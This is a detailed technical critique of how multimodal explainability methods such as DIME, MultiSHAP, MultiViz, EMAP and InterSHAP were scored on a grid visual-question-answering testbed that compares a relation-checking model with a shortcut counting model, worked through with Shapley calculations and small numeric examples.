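For the pure model, Belsare and colleagues require almost no attribution on distractors. The table above does too, but only on the assumption that the model doesn't use them. A model has to process a red square in some way to detect that it is on the wrong side of the circle. Whether the square should then receive any attribution depends on the definition of attribution.

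The simplest definition of an object's effect is the change in the model's answer when only that object is removed from the full scene, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do with the parts of their birds. Removing either adversarial distractor leaves the relation-checking model's answer at 2, so both get zero. For a model that counts all the red squares, removing any of the four lowers the answer from 4 to 3. This definition therefore sets the right requirement for explanations of both models. Researchers can also measure these effects on the trained models instead of assuming them, though they would still have to move the anchors instead of removing them.

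Shapley values give a different result because their calculation also includes scenes with several objects missing. They depend on what the pure model does when the question mentions a blue circle and the scene contains none. The model may skip the relation to the missing anchor, in which case the red square at (5,2) counts only when the circle is absent. If the objects enter the scene in random order, the square comes before the circle in half of the orders. In those orders, the square raises the count by one and the circle then lowers it by one, so the square gets a value of ½ and the circle gets −½. The square at (2,5) and the green triangle form a second pair of the same kind.

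The model might instead count targets only when both anchors, the circle and the triangle, are present. Adding a target to the count then requires that target and both anchors, so the three share the credit equally.

| | Pure model skips the relation to a missing anchor | Pure model counts nothing if an anchor is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Each target | 1 | ⅓ |
| Each anchor | −½ | ⅔ |
| Each adversarial distractor | ½ | 0 |
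| Anchors' share of absolute attribution | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Distractors' share of absolute attribution | 0.25 | 0 |
| RMA, combined mask | 0.75 | 1.0 |

In both columns, the values add up to the correct answer, 2. The two versions of the model behave identically on every spatial question in the dataset because the anchors are always present. Yet a correct Shapley explanation scores 0.75 for one version and 1.0 for the other. By Belsare and colleagues' standard, an explainer that correctly calculated the values in the left-hand column would count as unfaithful.

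### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable has no statistical association with the quantity a model predicts, but it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need age to determine whether a reading is high, which makes age a suppressor.

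The simplest mathematical example has a target Y and two inputs, where X₂ is independent of Y and X₁ = Y − X₂. Since X₁ + X₂ = Y, the best model gives both inputs a weight of 1, although X₂ alone contains no information about Y. In a second example, X₁ is Y plus noise, and X₂ is only noise, correlated with the noise in X₁. If the correlation is c and the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best linear model gives X₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ relative to X₁. With c = 0.9 and s₁ twice s₂, the weight on X₂ is 1.8 times the weight on X₁ in magnitude.

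The first example fits a model that counts all the matching objects and subtracts those on the wrong side. If N is the total and E is the number it excludes, the answer is N − E, which is 4 − 2 in the worked scene. E is needed to correct N, even though E alone is almost useless for predicting the answer. E is slightly predictive because a scene with more targets has less room for distractors.

Adding a red square on the wrong side of the circle raises both N and E by one, so the answer stays the same. Haufe and colleagues note the same effect in their example, where changing X₂ in the world also changes X₁ and the model's output doesn't change. An explainer that only compares scenes with and without the square would therefore give the square an attribution of zero. An explainer that traces activity through the network might find one route by which the square raises the answer and another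 by which it lowers it. Its attribution then depends on whether it adds the two effects before or after discarding their signs.

Haufe and colleagues argue that crediting suppressors makes explanations misleading. They propose that an attribution should be non-zero only if the input is statistically associated with the target, and report that gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Shapley values all violate this requirement. They add that the result for Shapley values may depend on how one defines a coalition's worth, as it does in the two columns above. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already defined importance as statistical dependence on the target and found that many popular explainers performed poorly by that measure.

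The reason for the requirement is how people use explanations. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be using it to predict job performance or to remove an effect of sex from some other input. A regulator who sees only that sex has a large attribution can't tell which. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) makes a similar point about confounders, which create a misleading association by influencing both the target and another input. Explainers do not distinguish confounders from suppressors.

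A heatmap of the grid has the same ambiguity. If it highlights a red square on the wrong side of the circle, the model may have counted the square or excluded it. Signed attributions can help, but RMA discards the signs.

Explainers can be designed to ignore suppressors. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) present PatternLocal, which starts from a local linear approximation such as LIME's and converts its weights into a description of how the inputs vary with the model's output. In the first mathematical example, X₂ has a weight of 1 but does not vary with the output, so PatternLocal assigns it no importance. On XAI-TRIS, a benchmark that includes non-linear tasks, PatternLocal consistently outperformed other explainers and reduced false attributions.

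However, the requirement that Haufe and colleagues propose does not suit a testbed for cross-modal interaction. In the exclusive-or task, neither bit alone is statistically associated with the answer, so both would have to get zero, although together they determine it completely. The requirement also refers to the correct answer, whereas faithfulness concerns what the model computes. Haufe and colleagues recognise this difference and argue that explaining only the model cannot serve most of the purposes for which people want explanations. They also object to tests that delete an input and look for a drop in performance, because removing a suppressor causes a drop too. However, that drop is the correct result for someone who only wants to know what the model relies on.

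Association with the model's output comes closer to what Belsare and colleagues want than association with the correct answer does. The pure model's output should hardly vary with the number of adversarial distractors, while the shortcut model's output should rise with it. It is reasonable to demand zero attribution for the pure model from an explainer that claims to measure this kind of effect, but not from every explainer that claims to describe how the model reached its answer.

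Comparing the two models on the same pure scene requires fewer assumptions. For the pure model, equal shares give 50% of the attribution to the anchors and none to the distractors. The first Shapley calculation gives 25% to each group, and the second gives 67% to the anchors and none to the distractors. For the shortcut model, all three approaches give 50% to the distractors and none to the anchors. Whichever definition of credit an explainer uses, its attribution should therefore shift from the anchors to the adversarial distractors when the shortcut model replaces the pure one.

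## What heatmap methods reported about the two models

Belsare and colleagues ran three local explainers on the pure and shortcut models and concluded that none of them could distinguish the two. Their published tables don't test this directly, because they score each model only on its own dataset, against the combined mask of anchors and targets. A perfect explainer would therefore get an RMA of 1.0 for both models. The tables are more informative about how well each explainer locates objects, which differs a great deal among the three.

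The explainers are DIME, MultiSHAP and MultiViz. Each is designed to isolate the part of a model's output that depends on image and text together, using a different method.

### DIME: subtracting what each input does alone

*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that answers "glass" when asked what a table is made of. LIME on its own highlights both the glass table and a glass bottle, because the bottle raises the score for "glass" whatever the question is. DIME subtracts such effects before it draws the heatmap, and in this example only the table remains highlighted.

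The method splits the model's output M into a unimodal part, UC, and an interaction part, MI:

UC = E_image[M] + E_text[M] − E_image,text[M]

MI = M − UC

E_image[M] is the average output over many images with the text held fixed, E_text[M] is the average over many texts with the image held fixed, and the last average is over all image-text pairs. MI is therefore the interaction term v(image, text) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither), where v averages the output over other inputs in place of any that are missing.

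Suppose a model outputs the number of squares of the colour named in the question. One image has three red squares and one green square, and another has one of each. Each image is paired with a question about red and a question about green. The model's average output is 2 for the first image, 2 for the question about red, and 1.5 over all four pairs. For the first image and the question about red, the unimodal part is 2 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.5. The model outputs 3 for this pair, so the interaction part is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5.

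DIME then applies LIME to the interaction part. It hides random segments of the image many times, recomputes MI each time, and fits a linear model that predicts MI from which segments are visible. The weights of the segments form the heatmap. The same procedure works for words and the unimodal part.

Estimating the averages from N inputs takes N² runs of the model, because every image must be paired with every text. Repeating this for each of S altered images would take S × N² runs. Lyu and colleagues instead store the first N² outputs and recompute only the N pairings of each altered image. With N = 50 and S = 1,000, after the initial 2,500 runs, an explanation takes 50,000 runs instead of 2.5 million.

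Lyu and colleagues checked DIME on an artificial task with a known answer. Each input was a pair of vectors of ten random numbers, and the label depended on the sign of the sum of all twenty numbers plus the dot product of the vectors. Only the dot product involves an interaction between the vectors. A small network learned the task with 97.3% accuracy. DIME's interaction weights correlated at about 0.95 with the products that make up the dot product, and hardly at all with the numbers themselves. Plain LIME's weights mixed the two, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.70. This is good evidence that DIME separates interactions from additive effects on inputs of this kind, where any pair of vectors is as natural as any other.

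They also tried DIME on MDETR, the architecture that GridVQA-X uses, after training it on CLEVR. When they swapped the question for another about the same image, the image heatmap for the interaction part changed noticeably (an average cosine distance of 0.295), while the heatmap for the unimodal part hardly changed (0.005). The second result is mainly a check on the code, because the image's contribution to the unimodal part by definition doesn't depend on the question.

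DIME's averages are harder to justify on the grid. If we pair the worked scene with a question from another scene, the question will often mention an anchor that isn't in the worked scene. Neither model was trained on such questions, so the outputs are arbitrary, and DIME subtracts their average from the output it is explaining.

### MultiSHAP: scoring pairs of patches and words

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, give a separate score to every pair of an image patch and a word. Let F be the set of all patches and words, and let S be a coalition that contains neither patch i nor word j. The value v(S) is the model's score for an answer when only the parts in S are visible. The effect of the pair on top of S is

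Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

and the pair's score is a weighted sum over all possible coalitions:

Φᵢⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 2)! / (2 (|F| − 1)!) ] · Δᵢⱼ(S)

This is the Shapley interaction index, halved as in InterSHAP. The factorials give each coalition size the same total weight. A positive score means the patch and the word raise the answer's score more together than separately. A negative score means they conflict or duplicate each other.

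Wang and Wang divide an image into 49 patches. A ten-word question brings the total to 59 parts, so an exact calculation would need 2⁵⁷ (about 10¹⁷) coalitions for each pair. They therefore sample K coalitions, usually between 32 and 128, and average Δ over them. The number of model runs grows with K times the number of patches times the number of words, or about 63,000 for K = 128 in this example. On a laptop, one explanation took 17.5 seconds with K = 32 and 70 seconds with K = 128.

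The published algorithm draws coalitions uniformly at random, so nearly all of them contain about half of the parts, which doesn't match the weights in the formula. The accompanying text describes sampling evenly across coalition sizes, which would fix the mismatch. Under uniform sampling, a given patch and word are both absent from only a quarter of the coalitions, so K = 128 gives about 32 measurements per pair.

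Wang and Wang support the method with case studies, none of which has a known correct explanation. In one, a model correctly answers "no" to "Are both dogs white?", and the word "white" has negative interactions with the white dog. They interpret this as the model discounting evidence that would favour "yes". This interpretation is plausible given the photograph, but it needs independent evidence about the model.

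### MultiViz: differentiating twice

*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) combines several visualisations of a multimodal model. Belsare and colleagues tested the one that uses gradients to find cross-modal interactions. If a function is additive, so that f(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), differentiating with respect to x₁ removes g₂, and differentiating the result with respect to x₂ gives zero. A nonzero mixed second derivative is therefore a sign of interaction.

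To draw a heatmap, the user picks a word, and the method computes how the output changes with each number in the word's vector. It adds these gradients, then computes how the sum changes with each pixel. The pixels with the largest results are the ones that interact with the word. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, choosing "birds" highlights the birds in a photograph.

They describe second derivatives as necessary and sufficient for finding interactions, but this is wrong for functions with sharp bends. For inputs of 0 or 1, the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes a logical AND, since it equals 1 only when both inputs are 1. Its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it doesn't exist. Many neural networks contain units of this shape, so the method can miss interactions that comparing whole inputs would find.

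In the main test of MultiViz, people predicted a model's answers from the visualisations. On questions about photographs, users were right 55% of the time when they saw only the heatmaps for single modalities, 65% when they also saw the cross-modal heatmaps, and 81.7% when they saw every visualisation. Each condition had three users and 20 examples. Liang and colleagues also report that MultiViz's heatmaps change, as they should, when random numbers replace the model's learned weights. Neither test shows whether a heatmap marks the objects that a model used.

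### Scores by question type

Belsare and colleagues publish RMA and IoU for each explainer on each of the 38 groups of questions. The table below averages these scores, weighting each group equally. "Pure" means the pure model on the pure dataset, and "shortcut" means the shortcut model on the shortcut dataset.

| | DIME, pure | DIME, shortcut | MultiSHAP, pure | MultiSHAP, shortcut | MultiViz, pure | MultiViz, shortcut |
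|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMA, attribute-only | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| RMA, spatial counting | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| RMA, spatial existence | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| RMA, comparison | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| RMA, all groups | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| IoU, all groups | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

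In the worked scene, the mask covers four cells of the 5×5 grid, so a heatmap spread evenly over the grid would have an RMA of 4/25, or 0.16. A heatmap that gave equal attribution to all seven objects, regardless of the question, would score 4/7, or 0.57. The scene belongs to the group of sparse mixed counting questions with two anchors. On that group, for the pure model, DIME scored 0.31, MultiViz 0.48 and MultiSHAP 0.70. Only MultiSHAP scored higher than marking every object equally would in the worked scene.

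DIME's heatmaps are diffuse by either measure. Most of the attribution falls outside the objects the question is about, and the highlighted area overlaps poorly with the mask. An RMA of 0.28 would be a poor score for the pure model, whether credit is split equally or by either of the Shapley calculations for the worked scene. It is also poor for the shortcut model on its own dataset, where the targets should receive all the attribution.

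Belsare and colleagues say that DIME's heatmaps for the shortcut model overlap the true targets by accident, which makes the model's reasoning falsely appear correct. But the shortcut model does use the targets, so attribution on them is correct for both models and can't hide the shortcut by itself, although attribution on the anchors could.

MultiSHAP locates objects much better. Its IoU for the pure model exceeds 0.50 in 16 of the 38 groups and reaches 0.84 on sparse comparison questions at depth 1. IoU is lower for questions with a spatial relation, averaging 0.53 for counting and 0.41 for existence, compared with 0.66 for attribute-only questions.

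MultiViz has a moderate RMA and an extremely low IoU, which Belsare and colleagues call a total collapse of spatial grounding. But a heatmap that highlights only a few pixels, many of them on the objects, would produce the same pattern. Suppose the mask covers 1,000 pixels and a heatmap highlights 100 scattered pixels, half of them inside the mask. The overlap is 50 pixels and the combined area is 1,050, so the IoU is about 0.05, while the RMA can be close to 0.5. The low IoU therefore shows that the highlighted pixels cover little of the objects, but not that they are in random places.

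### Crowded scenes and smaller masks

DIME's RMA rises in dense scenes when the question asks for a count. For the pure model, the average RMA over all eleven counting groups goes from 0.30 in sparse scenes to 0.38 in dense ones, while the IoU stays at 0.23. Belsare and colleagues attribute the rise to crowding, because more targets make the mask larger and a diffuse heatmap then overlaps it more.

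The results by depth support them. On spatial counting questions with one anchor, RMA rises from 0.27 to 0.37. With two anchors it rises from 0.28 to 0.31, and with three it falls from 0.31 to 0.28. Few cells satisfy three relations at once, so most objects in a dense scene at depth 3 have to be distractors, and the mask grows little or not at all. Raw RMA depends on both the quality of the heatmap and the size of the mask. Dividing it by the mask's share of the image would correct for mask size, because an even heatmap would then score 1 in every scene.

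Mask size may also explain why MultiSHAP's RMA for the pure model is 0.62 on spatial counting questions but only 0.39 on spatial existence questions. Belsare and colleagues instead argue that adversarial distractors overwhelm the single true target in existence questions. However, a similar drop occurs on the shortcut dataset, from 0.74 to 0.50, which has no adversarial distractors. DIME and MultiViz also score lower on existence questions for both models.

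A more likely cause is that existence questions have smaller masks. A scene where the answer is "no" has no target to mark, so anything an explainer assigns to the ruled-out objects counts as an error. The caption to the paper's results mentions reliance on mask volume, which fits the evidence better than the explanation in the text.

### Does MultiSHAP favour the shortcut model?

Belsare and colleagues claim that MultiSHAP, a local explainer, structurally favors the shortcut model. They base this on an average RMA of 0.689 for the shortcut model and 0.616 for the pure one. They argue that Shapley calculations are better suited to a model that matches single features than to one that combines several conditions.

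Averaging the published groups gives slightly different figures.

| MultiSHAP, average RMA | Pure | Shortcut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse scenes | 0.615 | 0.683 | 0.068 |
| Dense scenes | 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.096 |
| Both | 0.560 | 0.642 | 0.082 |

The headline figures are close to the averages for sparse scenes alone. Including dense scenes lowers both scores and slightly widens the gap, so the direction of the result is the same either way. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because the two columns also differ in their images.

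Unlike shortcut scenes, pure scenes contain objects outside the mask that look like targets. Any explainer that responds to these objects, including an exact Shapley calculation, will score lower on the pure dataset, whichever model it explains. If the pure model skips the relation to a missing anchor, the correct Shapley values for the worked scene give an RMA of 0.75. For the shortcut model on the recoloured scene, they give 1.0. A perfectly accurate explainer could therefore produce a gap in the reported direction.

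If MultiSHAP scored higher on the shortcut model because that model ignores spatial relations, the gap should disappear on attribute-only questions. These questions contain no spatial relation, so both models should follow the same rule on them, and both datasets fill their scenes in the same way. But on attribute-only counting questions, RMA is 0.68 for the pure model and 0.80 for the shortcut model, a 12-point gap that is about as large as the one on spatial counting questions.

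On comparison questions, which also lack a relation, the gap reverses in five of six groups. Something other than the use of relations must therefore affect the scores. The two networks may have learned to detect objects in slightly different ways, or the scenes may differ in a way the dataset descriptions omit. Chance could also contribute, since standard deviations within a group are often 10 to 25 points and the paper doesn't state how many questions each average covers.

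By contrast, MultiSHAP's IoU is higher on the pure model (0.51) than on the other model (0.46). Someone who looked only at IoU could claim that the method works better on the model that checks relations.

There is a better reason to expect this second difference. If MultiSHAP did not highlight the anchors for the shortcut model, as it should not, its heatmaps would cover less of the combined mask. On mixed counting questions with two or three anchors, IoU falls from 0.53 for the pure model to 0.39 for the shortcut model. But it also falls from 0.58 to 0.45 on comparison questions, where there is no relation for the shortcut model to ignore. The anchors could still contribute to the drop on counting questions, but we can't tell from the combined score.

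Belsare and colleagues describe MultiViz's RMA as statistically identical for the two models, at about 0.44, and call this absolute model blindness. The averages are 0.44 for both models in sparse scenes, and 0.44 and 0.42 over both densities, but the scores for individual groups vary much more. On dense attribute-only existence questions, the pure model scores 0.48 and the shortcut model 0.29. On dense shape-only existence questions at depth 2, they score 0.31 and 0.45, respectively. These differences cancel in the average. They are hard to reconcile with heatmaps that don't depend on the model being explained, though they don't show that MultiViz detects the shortcut.

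### When marking a distractor is correct

Belsare and colleagues report that MultiSHAP highlights every object with the target's colour and shape, including the adversarial distractors. They take this as proof that the method can't represent a spatial relation. They base the observation on looking at heatmaps, and their tables don't score distractors separately, but the scores they do give are partly consistent with it. On spatial counting questions, MultiSHAP's RMA for the pure model falls by 12 points from sparse to dense scenes, which contain more adversarial distractors. It falls by 5 points for the shortcut model, whose own dataset contains no adversarial distractors. On existence questions, it falls by about the same amount for both models.

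Even if the observation is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, as a small example shows. A scene has a blue circle with one red square on each side, and the question is how many red squares are left of the circle. Suppose that both models count nothing when the word "red" is hidden, and that the relation-checking model counts the red squares on both sides when the word "left" is hidden. For simplicity, the output is the count, only the right-hand square and these two words can be hidden, and the scores leave out the halving.

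We first score the right-hand square with the word "red" in the relation-checking model. If "left" is hidden, Δ is 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1, because the model counts the square only when "red" is visible. If "left" is visible, Δ is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The average is ½. For the square and the word "left", Δ is 0 if "red" is hidden and 1 − 2 − 1 + 1 = −1 if it is visible, because "left" stops the model from counting the square. The average is −½.

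| Scores of the red square on the wrong side | With "red" | With "left" | Sum with signs | Sum without signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation-checking model | ½ | −½ | 0 | 1 |
| Counting model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both models should therefore have non-zero scores at the wrong-side square. In the relation-checking model, the negative score between that square and "left" reflects the spatial relation, and is similar to the negative interaction between the word "white" and the white dog. Adding the scores with their signs separates the models as the testbed requires, but dropping the signs before adding makes the models look the same.

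Wang and Wang suggest averaging the signed scores over the words to get a single heatmap. Belsare and colleagues don't specify how they combined the words, and RMA then takes the absolute value of the combined scores. MultiSHAP may well mark distractors that it shouldn't, but to confirm this, researchers would have to check the scores for each word, or at least show that the signed sum at the distractors is as large for the pure model as for the shortcut model.

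The real method also explains the score of one answer rather than the count, so its values would differ from those in the table. Their signs would still carry information that RMA discards.

### The method or its settings

Each explainer has settings that can change its heatmaps as much as the choice of model does. Belsare and colleagues don't report the size of the image patches, what replaced the hidden parts, or how many samples they used, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the method itself or from the settings they chose.

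Patch size limits the IoU a method can reach. Wang and Wang's images are 224 pixels wide, with patches of 32 pixels. On a 5×5 grid, each cell would be 44.8 pixels wide, so most patch edges would cut through cells. If a mask filled one whole cell, no selection of patches could reach an IoU above about 0.57. Since MultiSHAP averaged 0.84 in one group, Belsare and colleagues probably used patches that fitted the cells more closely.

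That would be a sensible choice, but it favors MultiSHAP over MultiViz, which assigns a separate value to each pixel. MultiSHAP's heatmap is made of blocks about the size of an object, and a highlighted block covers the object by construction. Summing MultiViz's values within each block before thresholding would make the comparison fairer. If MultiViz's IoU stayed near 0.05, the claim of collapsed grounding would be much stronger.

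DIME depends on how LIME divides the image. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same weight, so if an object fills a quarter of its segment, three quarters of the attribution lands on the background even when the weight is right. Segments that match the cells would remove this effect. A linear fit also has trouble with a rule that requires several objects together, which changing the segments would not fix.

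The replacement for a hidden part also matters. MultiSHAP blacks out a hidden patch by setting its pixels to zero, and it replaces a hidden word with a mask symbol. Unless the grid's background is black, the model receives scenes with black squares that were absent from its training data. The GridVQA-X generator could avoid this by redrawing the cell as empty, much as FunnyBirds does with missing parts. A neutral replacement for the word "left" would be harder to find, because a question without a direction has no correct answer.

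Too few samples add noise, which RMA counts as attribution. Even if a background patch has no true interaction with any word, its estimated score will be slightly above or below zero, and taking the absolute value makes it positive. With a few marked objects and many empty patches, these small errors can add up to a large share of the total. In Wang and Wang's tests on photographs, positive interactions made up 52% to 56% of the total strength on average, close to the 50% that noise centred on zero would give. This is a reason to repeat the calculation with more coalitions and check whether the RMA rises, though it doesn't mean that the scores were mostly noise.

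MultiViz does not sample coalitions, but its user has to choose a word. In the worked scene, a good heatmap would highlight the anchor for "circle" and the red squares for "red". Neither heatmap would match the combined mask. A low score against that mask may therefore reflect the choice of word, or how Belsare and colleagues merged the heatmaps for different words.

Even so, DIME's maps were diffuse and MultiViz's coverage was poor. Someone who ran these methods in the same way on a similar model would get heatmaps that give little help in finding the relevant objects. The settings do matter to the broader claim that the methods themselves cannot do better.

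### Running both models on the same scenes

Testing whether the explainers can distinguish the two models requires the cross-evaluation, in which both models receive the same pure scenes. Belsare and colleagues define the right criterion for this test, which is that the distractors should get almost no attribution for the pure model and a high share for the shortcut model. Some of their figures cover this scenario, but the detailed tables omit it, and neither the text nor the tables give separate scores for the anchors or the distractors.

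An explainer would fail to detect the shortcut if its shares for the anchors and the adversarial distractors did not change between the two models. An explainer could mark some distractors for the pure model and still pass, as long as their share was clearly higher for the shortcut model. Attribute-only questions would be a control, because the shares should hardly differ between the models on those questions.

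The test also requires choosing which answer to explain, the model's prediction or the correct answer. Wang and Wang describe their score as the one for the predicted answer but then define it with the correct answer. The choice rarely matters when each model is tested on its own dataset, because its predictions are almost always correct. In the worked scene, however, the shortcut model would answer 4 when the correct answer is 2. Explaining the model's answer requires the score for "4". Hiding one of the four red squares should lower that score, but it might raise the score for "2", since three is closer to two.

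Researchers could make the test of MultiSHAP more specific by using its scores for individual words. The red squares on the wrong side of an anchor should have a negative interaction with the direction word in the pure model and none in the shortcut model. Unlike an image mask, this would directly test whether MultiSHAP identifies the words that the shortcut does not use.

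## What whole-model interaction scores reported

EMAP and InterSHAP, the two global methods that Belsare and colleagues tested, each give one number for how much of a model's behaviour on a dataset comes from image and text acting together. They do not mark objects. Belsare and colleagues concluded that EMAP finds deep interaction in a model that has none, and that both scores move the wrong way as questions get harder. Neither conclusion follows from the scores' definitions, but the definitions do explain why such a score is poorly suited to detecting the shortcut.

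### EMAP: the nearest additive model

Empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP) replaces a model's outputs with those of the closest additive model, which can only add an image score to a text score. If the replacement is as accurate as the original, the original's cross-modal interactions did not improve its accuracy on that dataset.

The replacement is the same quantity that DIME subtracts before it draws a heatmap, and computing it likewise takes N² runs for N image-text pairs. For image i and text j:

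additive(i, j) = average for image i over all texts + average for text j over all images − overall average

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive set of predictions comes as close to the N² outputs in total squared error. One of their displayed equations adds the overall average, but their algorithm and worked example subtract it.

The effect appears with just two images and two questions. Image A has two red squares and one yellow square, and image B has one red square and three yellow squares. The questions are "How many red squares are there?" and "How many yellow squares are there?" The model always counts correctly.

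| | Red: model | Red: additive | Yellow: model | Yellow: additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Image B | 1 | 1.75 | 3 | 2.25 |

The first additive value is 1.5 + 1.5 − 1.75 = 1.25. An additive model can express that image B has more squares and that yellow squares are more common. It can't express that red outnumbers yellow in one image and yellow outnumbers red in the other, and after rounding it gets all four answers wrong. (Real models output a score for each possible answer instead of a count, and EMAP projects each of these scores separately.)

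Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on tasks that require interaction. In an artificial task whose answer depends on the product of image and text features, EMAP reduced a small network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8% (guessing gives 50%). They also tested LXMERT, a vision-language model, on VQA 2.0 and GQA, two sets of questions about photographs whose designers had balanced the questions so that neither input suffices alone. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4% and 18.1%, so the additive part of the model was still somewhat useful.

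EMAP therefore provides a pair of accuracies. The main text of GridVQA-X describes EMAP as a search for the smallest adversarial change that alters a model's classification, but its appendix describes the projection correctly. The paper then reports an "interaction fraction" without giving a formula for it, and Hessel and Lee do not define that quantity.

One candidate is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that its additive projection misses. In the example, the squared distances of the four outputs from their average add up to 2.75, and the squared gaps between the outputs and the projection add up to 2.25, so the share is 82%. Another candidate is the share of correct answers lost in the projection, which is 100% here. The two can differ much more, as with a logical AND of one image bit and one text bit. There the projection misses a third of the variation but loses no correct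 answers, because it still gives the highest value to the one case where both bits are 1.

### InterSHAP: interaction as a share of behaviour

InterSHAP starts from the interaction term, D = v(image, text) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither). The Shapley interaction index halves D, but Wenderoth and colleagues count it twice, once for each order of the two modalities, so the halving drops out. They then subtract the interaction from each modality's Shapley value. With two modalities, this leaves the effect of adding that modality alone, which is v(image) − v(neither) for the image and v(text) − v(neither) for the text. The score for a whole dataset is

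InterSHAP = |mean D| / (|mean image effect| + |mean text effect| + |mean D|)

*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* computes the score differently. In its brain-tumour example, the interaction term is 0.05 and the full output is 1.05, so the formula above gives 4.8%. The paper reports 2.4% because it counts only half of the interaction term and leaves the other half in one of the single-modality effects.

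Taking the mean before the absolute value lets opposite effects cancel. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this order to avoid inflating the score, but it can also inflate it. Suppose the dataset consists of image A with the red question and image B with the yellow question, and averages stand in for missing inputs. D is 0.75 for both pairs. The image effect and the text effect are both −0.25 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second, so their means are zero and InterSHAP is 100%. A local version of the score, which computes the share for each input before averaging, gives 0.75/1.25, or 60%.

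The contributions also depend on the choice of stand-in, as Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Modality Decides?*. They use the same three terms, but their stand-ins are edited versions of the image and text that change the model's prediction. They also note that absolute shares hide signs and cancellation. If image B and the yellow question stand in for missing inputs when we explain the answer to image A and the red question, D is 2 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 3 and the other two effects are −2 each. The share is then 3/7, or 43%, compared with 60% when averages are the stand-ins.

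The scale of the output can create or remove interaction. The glioma paper measures interaction on the logarithm of a patient's risk, because converting log-risk to risk multiplies effects that the network only added. If the log-risk is 0 with neither input, 0.4 with only the first, 0.6 with only the second, and 1.0 with both, the interaction is zero. After exponentiation, it makes up 24% of the total. Hessel and Lee apply EMAP to raw answer scores, while Wenderoth and colleagues apply InterSHAP to probabilities, so an EMAP score of 0.8 and an InterSHAP score of 0.9 are not on the same scale.

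### Partial information decomposition

A third approach measures information instead of changes in output. Partial information decomposition (PID) divides what the image and the text reveal about the answer into four parts: redundant information R, which either input supplies alone, unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one of them supplies, and synergy S, which takes both. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023) sets out the conditions that Williams and Beer proposed for these parts in 2010. With X₁ for the image, X₂ for the text, Y for the answer and I for mutual information, they are:

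R + U₁ = I(X₁; Y)

R + U₂ = I(X₂; Y)

U₁ + S = I(X₁; Y | X₂)

U₂ + S = I(X₂; Y | X₁)

The last two lines measure what one input adds when the other is already known. The conditions imply that an older measure of three-way dependence equals R − S, or redundancy minus synergy. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises such measures for confounding the two. Suppose the image contains bits a and b, the text contains bits a and c, and the answer has two bits: a, and the exclusive-or of b and c. There is then one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, so the older measure is zero.

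Only three of the four conditions are independent, so they don't determine the four parts, and PID needs one more definition. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) uses one by Bertschinger and colleagues. This definition considers every way of re-pairing images and texts that preserves the image-answer and text-answer relations. Synergy is the total information in the real data minus the smallest total among these re-pairings. Other definitions of redundancy give different values, as *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) notes in its history of the method.

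Belsare and colleagues list PID as a third global method and describe it in their appendix, but they report no results for it.

### The additive fallacy check

The test for global methods is the additive fallacy check. As the number of anchors increases from one to three, the score should rise at every step for the pure model and stay the same for the shortcut model. This is reasonable enough, because the pure model has to satisfy more relations at once, while the shortcut model counts matching objects however many relations the question contains.

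On mixed counting questions, both scores fell for the pure model.

| Pure model, mixed counting | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| EMAP, interaction fraction | 0.821 | 0.673 |
| InterSHAP | 0.921 | 0.629 |

For the shortcut model, Belsare and colleagues plot the scores by depth and give one overall figure in the text, an EMAP interaction fraction of about 60%. They write that EMAP "hallucinates synergy" in this model. Both of the pure model's EMAP scores are higher than 60%, so the scores at least rank the two models in the right order. However, the two models ran on different datasets, and the paper doesn't tie the 60% to a particular group of questions.

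They also report that the InterSHAP score was higher on counting questions (0.921) than on equivalent existence questions (0.742), and attribute this to a bias towards larger masks. InterSHAP never receives a mask and treats the image as one block. More targets could still affect the score by changing the answers, but that would be an effect of the task, not a bias towards large areas.

### Counting is already an interaction

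The charge of hallucination assumes that the shortcut model has little real interaction to find. Belsare and colleagues don't work through a case by hand, but the example of the two images with red and yellow squares provides one. The model in that example only counts the objects that the question names, which is the bag-of-words shortcut. Its interaction is 60%, 82% or 100%, depending on the formula. (The 82% is close to the pure model's 0.821 only by coincidence.) A figure of about 60% for the shortcut model may therefore be correct.

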